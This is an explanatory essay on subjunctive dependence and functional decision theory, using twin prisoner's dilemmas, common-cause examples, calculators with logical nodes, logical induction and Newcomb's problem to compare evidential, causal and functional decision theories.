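# Subjunctive dependence as an explanation of correlations between causally disconnected systems

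## What can make two separate systems agree?

Subjunctive dependence is a relation between a physical system's behaviour and a mathematical function the system computes, in which the behaviour would have been different if the function's output had been different. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) named this relation in *Functional Decision Theory* and used it to explain how two systems can agree although neither acts on the other. On their account, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe show the same answer to the same sum because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky (2010) had already traced such agreement to a shared computation in *Timeless Decision Theory*. The subject involves both decision theory, which studies how a rational agent should choose, and the philosophy of causation, which has older explanations for agreement between distant systems.

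The agreement matters for choice in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The payoffs come from Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). Lewis treated the other prisoner as a more or less reliable replica of oneself and credited the case of the twins to the philosopher Robert Nozick.

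Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that, taken as evidence, gives the strongest reason to expect the best outcome. It recommends cooperating, because an agent's cooperation is excellent evidence that her twin cooperates too. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are expected to be best. It recommends defecting, because the agent cannot causally affect her twin's choice, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does.

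Both theories take it as given that the twins will probably agree, but neither explains why. An explanation has to begin with what it means for two things to correlate.

### Two kinds of correlation

Two events A and B are independent when the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities, p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B). Otherwise they are dependent, or correlated. Statisticians sometimes keep the word "correlation" for linear relationships between quantities, but the wider usage suits this subject better, and Papineau (2025) also adopts it in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*. Dependence in this sense has no direction. If rain makes a wet pavement more probable, then a wet pavement makes rain more probable by the same factor.

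The letter p, however, can stand for either a frequency or a degree of belief (a "credence"). Two variables have a frequency correlation when, across many cases, their values match more or less often than they would if the variables were independent. Two facts have a credal correlation when learning one changes how probable a reasoner finds the other, even in a case that will never recur.

Two events can be correlated in a person's beliefs without being correlated in how often they occur together. A coin of unknown bias is one example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses to illustrate that one toss can be evidence about the next without influencing it. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without knowing which kind it is. Before any toss, her probability that the second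 toss lands heads is 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, that probability rises to 0.82, because she probably has a coin of the first kind. But if she does have such a coin and tosses it many times in pairs, both tosses will land heads in about 81% of the pairs, as independence predicts (0.9 × 0.9). The correlation in her beliefs comes from her ignorance of the bias and disappears once she learns the bias.

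Writers on this subject interpret probability differently. Hans Reichenbach, whose work on common causes is discussed below, held a frequency theory. Lewis measured the agreement between prisoner and replica by conditional degrees of belief, which makes it credal. Yudkowsky says explicitly that a probability quantifies a state of mind. If someone draws from a churning barrel of 30 red balls and 10 white ones, the balls may move deterministically, and the 75% chance of drawing red then expresses what that person does not know. The difference is easy to miss because the same formulas hold under both interpretations. But a principle about the causes of frequency correlations does not automatically apply to credal ones, and because the twins decide only once, their correlation is in the first instance credal.

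### Where correlations ordinarily come from

Some agreement is luck. Two strangers who each flip a coin ten times have one chance in 1,024 of getting the same sequence, so among enough pairs a few will match. Yudkowsky imagines two coins in widely separated places that match for a thousand flips. For fair and unconnected coins, the chance of that is roughly one in 10³⁰¹, and nobody would accept it as just an unexplained correlation. According to Sober's *Common Cause Explanation*, Bertrand Russell, Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon all considered it a basic principle of science and common sense that matching events should be explained by a common cause rather than coincidence. Luck also fails to explain the twins' agreement, because anyone who knows about them expects their choices to match before either has chosen, and a lucky run of coin flips gives no reason to expect the next flip to match.

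Two things are often correlated because one causes the other, as when rain makes pavements wet. The correlation alone would fit equally well with wet pavements causing rain, or with a hidden third thing causing both. To find out which explanation is right, Yudkowsky describes pouring water on the pavement to see whether rain follows, then seeding the clouds to see whether the pavement gets wet. In the twins' case, neither can affect the other, because the example stipulates that their rooms are separate.

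A less familiar source is selection, which means looking only at cases that share a common effect. Papineau's example supposes that anxiety and body weight both contribute to high blood pressure and are otherwise unrelated. The two do not correlate in the whole population, but they correlate negatively among people who all have the same high blood pressure. If one of these people is not anxious, something else must be raising the pressure, so excess weight becomes more likely. The correlation comes from how the group was chosen, since neither factor influences the other and they have no common cause. Agreement between prisoners could arise in the same way. If an experimenter tested a thousand pairs of strangers and reported only the pairs that chose alike, every reported pair would agree, even though the strangers' reasoning was unrelated. Selection does not explain the twins' agreement either,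 because we expect them to agree based on how they reason, not on which results were reported.

That leaves the common cause, an earlier event or state that influences two later events which do not influence each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) retells Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady fall ill on the same nights more often than chance would predict. They eat together, and the food is sometimes tainted. If the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, then each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.89% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears when the two kinds of night are considered separately. Both fall ill on 64%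 of nights with tainted food (0.8 × 0.8) and on 1% of other nights (0.1 × 0.1), so the illnesses are independent within each group.

A variable screens off two correlated variables from each other if they become independent once its value is known. Reichenbach made screening off the core of a general principle in a book published in 1956, after his death. According to the principle, if A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause C that occurs before both and meets four conditions. A and B are independent given C, and also given the absence of C. A is more probable when C is present than when it is absent, and so is B. The correlation between A and B follows mathematically from these four conditions, and in this sense the common cause explains it. The principle can also cover causes with many possible values and sets of several common causes, which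 must jointly screen off A and B from each other.

The principle has disputed exceptions, including correlations in quantum mechanics, but two of its features matter even where it is undisputed. First, it concerns the correlation across many nights and does not settle what happened on any one of them. When both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 0.88, so on roughly one such night in eight it was not. Second, it requires something that both screens off the correlation and is an earlier event. Something could in principle screen off the correlation without being an earlier event.

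### One die roll in two envelopes

Causal graphs, a notation that Yudkowsky borrows from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, help show exactly what a common cause does. Each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. A fixed rule determines each variable's value from the values of its direct causes and an "error term", which stands for all the influences that the graph leaves out. Despite its name, an error term need not contain any mistake or noise, and can be any information that the graph does not show.

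In Yudkowsky's example, someone rolls a six-sided die, writes the result on paper and sends sealed copies to Outer Mongolia and Neptune. At each place, a confederate rolls a new die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. The two rolls are timed so that light could not travel from one to the other, so neither can affect the other. What should an observer who has seen none of the numbers expect of the two sums?

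The sums in Mongolia and on Neptune are not independent, because each adds a local die roll to the same unknown number in the envelope. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope must hold at least 4, because the die can add no more than 6, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. A modeller who treats the two places separately might draw an arrow from each die to its local sum and put the envelope's number in each sum's error term. The resulting graph has two unconnected pieces, so it wrongly implies that the sums are independent.

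The graph went wrong because it violated the Markov condition, which requires each variable in a causal graph to be independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. Yudkowsky's version requires all the error terms to be independent of one another, which implies the condition as worded here. But the error terms of the two sums were the same number, the one in the envelopes. The fix is to take that number out of the error terms and give it its own point, with an arrow to each sum. The two sums then depend on three independent rolls, and no hidden connection remains.

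Before anyone looks, the probability that Neptune shows 4 is 1/12, since 3 of the 36 combinations of two dice add up to 4. Once Mongolia shows 10, the envelope must hold 4, 5 or 6, each with probability 1/3, so Neptune cannot show 4. The probability that Neptune also shows 10 doubles, from 1/12 to 1/6. Over many repetitions, the two sums have a correlation coefficient of 0.5 (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), because half of the variation in each sum comes from the shared roll and half from the local roll.

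| Information or action | Probability that Neptune shows 4 | Probability that Neptune shows 10 | Average sum on Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7 |
| Mongolia shows 10 | 0 | 1/6 | 8.5 |
| The envelopes hold a 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 7.5 |
| The envelopes hold a 4 and Mongolia shows 10 | 0 | 1/6 | 7.5 |
| Someone writes down 10 in Mongolia, whatever the dice show | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7 |

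Anyone who knows that the envelopes hold a 4 learns nothing more about Neptune's sum from hearing that Mongolia shows 10. The envelope's number screens off the two sums from each other, just as the tainted food screened off the two illnesses. The coin example had one kind of correlation without the other, and this example has the reverse. A person who opens an envelope before each round never learns anything more about one sum from the other, yet her records of many rounds will still show the coefficient of 0.5.

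Selection can also produce a correlation in this example. The envelope's number and the Mongolian die are independent, but if we keep only the rounds in which the total shown in Mongolia was 10, the two numbers must be 4 and 6, 5 and 5, or 6 and 4, so either one determines the other.

The table's last line describes an intervention, which means setting a variable in a graph directly, cutting the arrows leading into it and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. If the confederate in Mongolia ignores both dice and writes down 10, the 10 gives no information about the envelope, and the probabilities for Neptune do not change. If instead someone turns the original die to 6 before making the copies, every possible sum on Neptune lies between 7 and 12. Pearl's approach uses this difference to distinguish causal influence from correlation. The envelope's number influences the sum on Neptune, while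 the Mongolian sum is only evidence about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way and has no essential connection with human action.

Yudkowsky uses the same distinction to write the two decision theories as formulas. Both rank an act by the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given that one observes the act, while CDT uses its probability given an intervention that sets the act. For the twins, let q be the agent's probability that the two choices match, and assume for simplicity that it is the same whichever act she observes. EDT then values cooperation at q × $1,000,000 and defection at q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000. It favors cooperation when q exceeds 0.5005, a threshold that Lewis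 worked out, although he thought defection was rational however alike the prisoners were. Under CDT, the intervention doesn't change the twin's probability p of cooperating, so cooperation is worth p × $1,000,000 and defection is worth exactly $1,000 more. The two theories therefore disagree even when the replica is barely more reliable than a coin flip.

CDT treats the twin's choice the way the graph treats the sum on Neptune, as something correlated with one's own act through a shared past. If whatever gave both twins the same way of reasoning works like the envelope, then someone who knew the complete physical state of both twins before they began to deliberate should learn nothing more about one twin's choice from the other's, as with the opened envelope. Yudkowsky devised a case with two calculators, in the same two places as the envelopes, in which this expectation fails.

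## Why does knowing all the physical causes leave two calculators correlated?

Yudkowsky's two calculators, one in Outer Mongolia and the other on Neptune, are both about to multiply 678 by 987, and both will display the result at 5 pm on Tuesday. As with the dice, the timing rules out any signal between them. Before Tuesday, an observer visits both calculators, inspects every transistor and concludes that each will do the multiplication correctly. She doesn't work out the product, but a trustworthy source tells her that it is either 669186 or 669168.

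She has no reason to favour either number, so she gives each a probability of 0.5. But she is almost certain that the displays will match. If she learns that the calculator in Mongolia shows 669186, her probability that the one on Neptune does too rises from 0.5 to nearly 1. The displays are therefore correlated in her beliefs, even though she knows the complete physical state of both machines. In the envelope example, the same kind of knowledge removed the correlation.

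### Can a multiplication have a probability?

Some statisticians would object to giving 669186 a probability of 0.5, because the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number that either is 669186 or isn't. Yudkowsky points out that a die roll is just as fixed once someone has written it down and sealed it in an envelope. He also mentions that he flipped a coin to decide which of the two candidates to list first. This raises the question of whether someone who rejects the 0.5 for 669186 can still say that the number listed first has an even chance of being right.

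His stronger reply concerns choice. Suppose someone must pick one of two gambles. In the first, she dies if the product is 669186. In the second, she dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so her chance of dying is 15 in 16. A sensible person who doesn't know the product takes the first gamble, and enough choices of this kind would show that her degree of belief that the product is 669186 is close to 0.5. The product is in fact 669186, so the first gamble would kill her, but choosing it was still sensible given what she knew.

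The observer has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates it with a computer that runs a known program. A person may be unsure of the output because a coin toss she did not see determined the input. Thinking will not tell her how the coin landed. Or she may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if it checks whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. She can remove this second kind of uncertainty by thinking alone. The calculator's observer can do the same. The last digits of 678 and 987 multiply to 56, so the product ends in 6 and must be 669186.

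The argument also depends on distinguishing algorithms from computations. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output varies with its inputs. A computation is an algorithm with fixed inputs, such as 678 × 987, so it has exactly one output. Yudkowsky assumes that a computation has the same output everywhere, and notes that nobody has yet found a place where 2 + 2 = 5.

### The graph with and without the logical node

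Yudkowsky represents the observer's situation with a causal graph of six variables. One is a logical node, which stands for the unknown output of a known computation.

| Variable | Direct causes in the graph | What the observer knows before 5 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Factory that made both calculators | None | That it produced two machines with the states she inspected |
| State of the Mongolian calculator | Factory | Everything |
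| State of the Neptunian calculator | Factory | Everything |
| Logical node: the output of 678 × 987 | None | 669186 or 669168, with probability 0.5 each |
| Mongolian display | State of the Mongolian calculator, logical node | Only what the other rows imply |
| Neptunian display | State of the Neptunian calculator, logical node | Only what the other rows imply |

Each display is a fixed function of its calculator's state and the output of the computation. All the uncertainty enters through two independent error terms, one for the factory and one for the logical node, so the graph satisfies the Markov condition. It also gives the right expectations, because both displays depend on the same unknown number. The probability that both show 669186 is about 0.5, as is the probability that both show 669168, and a mismatch is very unlikely.

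Without the logical node, the only connection between the displays runs from one display back through its calculator to the factory, then through the other calculator to its display. Since the observer knows the states of both calculators, the Markov condition requires the displays to be independent. Each display still has a probability of 0.5 of showing either number, so the probability that both show 669186 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each of the other three pairs also has probability 0.25. This graph therefore implies a 50% chance that two working calculators will give different answers to the same sum.

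Yudkowsky uses bets to show that nobody would act on these probabilities. The table gives the price at which he thinks the observer should accept or refuse each bet, and its average value with and without the logical node.

| Payout | Price | Average payout with the logical node | Average payout without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
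| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | Almost nothing | $25 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | Almost $2.10 | About $1.58 |

The two graphs lead to the same decisions about bets on a single display but different decisions about bets that involve both. Someone who relied on the graph without the logical node would pay up to $25 for the $100 bet, which can win only if a calculator malfunctions. She would also refuse the $2.10 bet. That bet yields a nearly certain profit of 10 cents, because if the displays match, one of them must meet its condition.

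Losing to a better-informed bookmaker does not by itself prove that a person's beliefs are unreasonable. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against anyone by knowing a logical fact that the other person doesn't. A bookmaker who has multiplied the last digits can also win money from the observer's 0.5. But to profit from the 0.25, he needs to know only that both machines are doing the same multiplication, which the observer also knows.

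Yudkowsky explains the difference using possible worlds. A world where both calculators correctly show 669168 is impossible, because 678 × 987 is not 669168. The observer can't see this yet, so she may reasonably give that world some probability. She can already see that something is wrong with a world where both calculators work perfectly but show different answers, so she should give that world none.

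### Why the factory cannot fill the gap

The factory is a common cause of the two calculators, and in some cases it would fully explain the correlation between their displays. Suppose a worker at the factory tossed a coin to decide whether both machines would compute 2 + 2 or 2 + 3. Before inspecting them, the observer would expect the displays to match without knowing whether they would show 4 or 5. After looking inside and finding 2 + 2 in both machines, she would expect both to show 4, and she would learn nothing new about one display from seeing the other.

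With 678 × 987, the same inspection settles every question about what the factory did, but she still doesn't know the product. More information about the factory would not help her, because the factory affects the displays only through the calculators' states, which she already knows completely. So although the factory explains why the machines are set up alike, it cannot explain why her remaining uncertainty about one display is tied to her uncertainty about the other.

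*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a short online summary of the theory, applies the same argument to calculators on Mars and Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. If their displays are still correlated after a complete inspection, the graph must be missing some common factor. The only thing the observer is still uncertain about is the result of the computation.

In the causal graph, the displays in Mongolia and on Neptune both need an arrow from a logical node, which represents the result of the computation. An arrow from one display to the other would not work, because covering the Mongolian display with a false label would change nothing on Neptune. An observer can never see the logical node directly and must infer its value from a physical process that she trusts to carry out the computation. Yudkowsky's examples are a hand calculator, a sum on paper and mental arithmetic, any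 one of which would tell her what to expect on both displays.

### Calculators that make mistakes

If the logical node behaves like an ordinary common cause, it should not always produce its effects, just as tainted food does not always make people ill. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes three slightly unreliable calculators, two of which show 56,088 while the third shows 56,086. Most people would conclude that the answer is probably 56,088. They would be inferring the unknown result from the displays, as a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms.

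Some numbers make this exact. Suppose that each calculator has a 1% chance of showing the wrong candidate, perhaps because stray radiation hits a transistor after the inspection. The errors are independent, and the observer still gives 669186 and 669168 equal odds. Two calculators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802.

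Without the logical node, the probability of agreement would still be 0.5.

Suppose that two calculators show 669186 and a third shows 669168. The probability of these three displays is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.009801, if the product is 669186, and 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000099, if it is 669168. The displays are 99 times more probable if the product is 669186, so the observer should assign that product a probability of 0.99. She would assign it the same probability after seeing just one calculator show 669186, because the calculator that disagrees cancels out one of the two that agree. If she had seen only the two that agree, her probability would be about 0.9999.

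The logical node also screens off the displays from each other. Once the observer has worked out that the product is 669186, she gives the calculator on Neptune a 99% chance of showing it, whatever the one in Mongolia shows. If the Mongolian calculator made a mistake, she would learn about a radiation strike in Mongolia but nothing about Neptune. This assumes the errors are independent. If a design fault could make both machines fail together, the graph would need another physical variable for it, but a complete inspection would reveal the fault.

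### Where the probabilities come from

So far the 0.5 has been an assumption. Yudkowsky does not say how to calculate the probabilities of a logical node, and for now recommends asking a human mathematician. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that 678 × 987 is 669186. A person certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would therefore have to be just as certain of the product, even if she had never done the multiplication. Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with a digit of π, and trace awareness of the problem back to at least Good's work of 1950.

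Their solution, logical induction, treats degrees of belief as market prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. In a shorter account of the same work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) interpret a 50% belief as a willingness to buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Each day, a slow process proves more sentences, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices.

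Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the process has proved the sentence, every share earns the trader a guaranteed 50 cents, so his profits grow without limit although he risked only a limited amount. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can exploit its prices in this way. The criterion considers only trading strategies whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion.

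Prices that meet the criterion behave much like the observer's beliefs about the calculators. If no quick method can predict which claims in a long series of mathematical claims are true, their prices settle at the fraction that are true. For example, if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the claim that a particular one is a 7 ends up priced at about 10 cents. The prices also come to reflect logical relations between claims long before anyone can work out which claims are true. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs eventually add up to about $1, even for inputs that the program has not finished processing.

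These results extend to two copies of a slow program that outputs 0 or 1 in no predictable pattern. For each new input, the price of either output settles near 50 cents. But the sentence that one copy outputs 0 and the other outputs 1 on the same input is always false, and the price of such sentences falls towards zero. The reasoner therefore gives each output a probability of about one half and a mismatch a probability close to zero, as the observer does. The comparison requires a slow program because traders could quickly work out a multiplication themselves, and the prices of products would soon be right.

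However, the guarantees apply only in the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day and the sequence of prices would still satisfy the criterion. No computer program could calculate, for every provable sentence, how long its price will take to get close to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they did not intend their method for practical use, and the observer cannot use it to choose a probability for one particular Tuesday. The method also assigns prices to mathematical sentences, whereas the observer wants to predict physical displays. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that it could also cover physical observations, but leave the details to later work. Still, they answer the statisticians' objection better than a gamble on someone's life does, because they show that beliefs about fixed mathematical facts can meet a precise standard.

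### Does the node explain the agreement?

Yudkowsky points out a limit to his argument. A logically omniscient person, who knew everything that followed from her beliefs, would never be uncertain about a calculation. After inspecting the calculators, she would assign probability 1 to each display showing 669186, and probability 1 × 1 = 1 to both showing it. The displays would therefore be independent for her, and she would not need a logical node.

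The correlation that remains after the inspection is therefore in the observer's beliefs, not in the frequencies of the results. Suppose someone resets the two calculators to the same initial state and runs them a thousand times. If they never make mistakes, both show 669186 every time, and results that never vary cannot correlate. If each has a 1% error rate, both will be right in about 98.01% of the runs, which is what independence predicts (0.99 × 0.99). Yet before the first run, the two displays have a correlation coefficient of 0.96 in the observer's beliefs. The same is true of the coin of unknown bias, except that the observer learns the coin's bias by watching it but could learn the calculators' product by reasoning alone.

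The states of the calculators already determine both displays, and the observer just hasn't worked out what they imply. Someone who wanted only physical causes in the graph could therefore deny that anything was missing from it. But the observer has to place her bets using reasoning she can carry out before 5 pm, and the physical graph combined with her probabilities of 0.5 leads to terrible bets.

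Yudkowsky claims only that uncertainty about the computation represented by the logical node follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about a cause. He denies that he is making a philosophical claim about the Platonic existence of computations, and he warns against reading the arrows to mean that an abstract product physically changes the displays. He adds that fundamental physics contains no calculators either, yet a graph with a variable called "calculator" can still yield good predictions.

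The logical node represents more than the observer's ignorance, because ignorance of two things does not make them correlated. If the calculator on Neptune were multiplying 451 by 823 instead, she might be equally ignorant of both products, but she would learn nothing useful about the Neptune display from the Mongolian one. The same is true of two dice in the air. Even if she knew exactly how each was moving, she probably couldn't work out how they would land. That is logical uncertainty too, but the dice are moving differently, so working out how one lands would not help her with the other. The calculators' displays are correlated for her because both machines carry out the same computation. That is a fact about the machines, and a logically omniscient person would know it as well.

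Thus, although the probabilities attached to the logical node describe the observer, its arrows describe the calculators. A physicist could trace the currents through each machine and explain separately why each displays 669186. Together, her two explanations would entail that the displays match. But they would not include the fact that any machine that correctly multiplies these two numbers must show the same result, which is why the match is no coincidence.

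This is still a weaker explanation than tainted food was for the two actors' illnesses. The food physically affected both actors, and if it had been fresh, they would probably have stayed well. The calculator argument shows that a reasoner with limited time needs something like a logical node to form sensible expectations. It doesn't show that the displays would have been different if the product had been different, which is the claim Yudkowsky and Soares made when they defined subjunctive dependence.

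## What is subjunctive dependence, and which correlations does it cover?

Subjunctive dependence concerns how the two calculators would have behaved if the product had been different, and not only what an observer should expect of them. The name comes from the subjunctive mood, used in sentences such as "if it were raining, the pavement would be wet".

In 2010 Yudkowsky described the relation in terms of abstract computations, their outputs and the physical systems that carry them out. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the term "subjunctive dependence" in 2017 to distinguish the relation from causal dependence and from mere statistical correlation. By their definition, when two physical systems compute the same function, "their behaviors 'subjunctively depend' upon that function".

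A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output, whatever method anyone uses to find it. Two calculators of different designs can therefore compute the same function, and if both work properly, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

On this definition, both displays depend on the function, and neither depends on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares remain agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations and other logical objects, so they are not committed to the view that mathematical objects govern machines. They say that they mention a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that one could instead describe the systems as depending on each other. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT with further examples, uses the second description and calls the outputs of two twins' algorithms "subjunctively interdependent".

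Subjunctive dependence can be used without settling what functions are, because a decision-maker needs only certain conditionals, such as "if the function's output were 7336, both displays would show 7336". Someone who believes that functions exist outside space and time can say that the function makes these conditionals true. Someone who believes that only physical things exist can treat "the function" as shorthand for the whole pattern of conditionals. Both will expect the same displays and make the same choices. But they will explain the agreement between the displays differently, because if "the function" is only shorthand for a pattern, it can't also produce that pattern.

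### The scribe and the pink calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use two examples to show which correlations subjunctive dependence covers. In the first, a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down its output. What she writes depends causally on the display. It also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something different if the calculator had shown something different. In the second, the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. There is no dependence between their colours, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

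Now suppose the Tokyo calculator is working out the same sum as the one in Paris, 6288 + 1048. The table compares what would follow from three changes.

| Supposed change | Scribe's note | Tokyo display | Colour of the Tokyo calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cosmic ray makes the Paris calculator show 7436 | 7436 | 7336 | Pink |
| The sum of 6288 and 1048 is some other number | That number | That number | Pink |
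| The scribe bought a green calculator | 7336 | 7336 | Pink |

The cosmic ray changes the scribe's note but nothing in Tokyo, because the note depends on the Paris display and the Tokyo calculator does not. A different sum would change the note and both displays.

Yudkowsky and Soares call causal dependence a special case of subjunctive dependence. This does not follow from their definition, because a scribe who copies digits need not compute any sum. The claim makes sense if they also use the term more broadly, for any case in which one thing would have been different if another had been. Dependence in this broad sense can run through a physical process, as it does from the Paris display to the scribe's note, or through a shared function, as it does for the two displays. An agent deciding what to do needs the broad sense, since she has to consider the ordinary effects of her act along with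 everything else her decision settles. But the narrow definition contains the new idea, because CDT already considers whatever an act causes.

The cosmic ray and the different sum also illustrate the distinction between types and tokens, which Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. The word "the" is a single type, and each printed "the" is a token of it. The cosmic ray changes one token, a single display on one occasion, while a different sum would change the type, so every working calculator would show a different answer for 6288 + 1048. A CDT agent evaluates an act by imagining a change to a token, her own act in her own room, whereas an FDT agent imagines a change to the type, the output of her decision function wherever anything computes it.

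### The agent's own decision as a logical node

Yudkowsky extends the idea from calculators to agents that make choices by using a version of Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. She has since gone away, and nothing the agent does now can change what box B holds.

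A CDT agent intervenes on her act, so the act has no causes in her graph. Yudkowsky points out that decisions have causes like everything else. People often predict one another's decisions, for example that a passer-by is more likely to pick up a $50 bill than a $1 bill. Clinical researchers toss coins to assign patients to treatments because their own choices would depend on the information they had. Yudkowsky therefore proposes that an agent represent her decision as the output of the computation she uses to decide, and give that output a logical node in her graph.

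The logical node becomes necessary when the same computation runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer and so can be copied exactly. At 7 am, experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy, and fill box B or leave it empty depending on which boxes the copy takes. At 8 am, the original Andy chooses. An observer might inspect Andy's complete state at 7 am and still be unable to work out what he will choose, but she would expect him and the copy to choose alike, just as she expected two calculators to show the same unknown product. Her graph therefore needs a logical node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to his choice and another to the copy's.

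Andy can use the same graph when he thinks about himself. Yudkowsky contrasts him with Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched the predictor succeed in a thousand games. When Bob sees another player take only box B, he confidently predicts that it holds a million dollars. But on his own turn, he treats the box's contents as independent of his choice. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

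Bob can reply that a choice should depend on what it causes rather than what it indicates. He can still agree that his choice is evidence about the box and advise his friends to bet accordingly. The example shows that CDT agents use one graph to predict and another to deliberate, but showing that this is a mistake requires a further argument.

### The three formulas

Like EDT and CDT, FDT ranks acts by their expected value (the probability-weighted average), and the three theories differ only in how the agent should imagine performing an act. Let V be the value of the outcome, a an act, and x whatever the agent has observed. Each theory then recommends the act a for which the following quantity is greatest:

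EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: E(V | Obs = x, do(Act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

An EDT agent updates on the act as evidence. The "do" in CDT's formula stands for an intervention on the physical act. *Cheating Death in Damascus* summarizes how FDT differs from CDT with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." FDT's formula intervenes on a logical node, FDT(P, G, x), which stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure when its inputs are her probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x.

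The FDT formula refers to the procedure that evaluates it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this self-reference is harmless. The agent needs a variable for the output of her procedure, but she doesn't need to know its value in advance, just as the calculators' observer could use a node for 678 × 987 without knowing the product. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

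EDT and CDT agents use an observation to revise their probabilities. An FDT agent instead uses it to select the node on which she intervenes, because her function may have different outputs for different observations. This difference matters when a predictor controls what the agent sees, but not in the cases below.

All three formulas give the same number when an act correlates with other things only because it causes them. They can diverge when the act has other correlations, and FDT's result then depends on which arrows leave the logical node. Yudkowsky and Soares take these arrows as given. Pearl developed methods for inferring causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. FDT's formula also requires the agent to imagine her function producing outputs that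 it could not have produced. There is no satisfactory account of how to do this, which they consider FDT's main drawback.

### Newcomb's problem and the twins

In an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her decision function to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. A separate variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99. If she sets the function's output to "take one box", box B holds the million with probability 0.99, so the expected value is

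0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If she sets it to "take both boxes", box B holds the million only if the predictor made a mistake, and the expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She therefore takes one box. An EDT agent who gives each act a nonzero probability gets the same two numbers, because taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there. For a CDT agent, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, just as defecting against the twin was worth $1,000 more than cooperating.

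An FDT agent who has followed this reasoning is almost certain that she will take only box B, and 99% certain that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to take box A as well, because she would reach that conclusion by the same function that the predictor modelled. To imagine taking both boxes, she must imagine that function producing a different output, and then the predictor would probably have left box B empty. She refuses to imagine a different choice while leaving an accurate prediction of that choice unchanged, but she does not believe that her choice sends a signal into the past.

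Causal decision theorists object that both boxes together contain $1,000 more than box B alone, whether box B is full or empty. This argument holds the contents of box B fixed and varies the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that each decision theory has its own way of holding things fixed, and therefore its own version of the argument, so such arguments cannot settle which theory is right.

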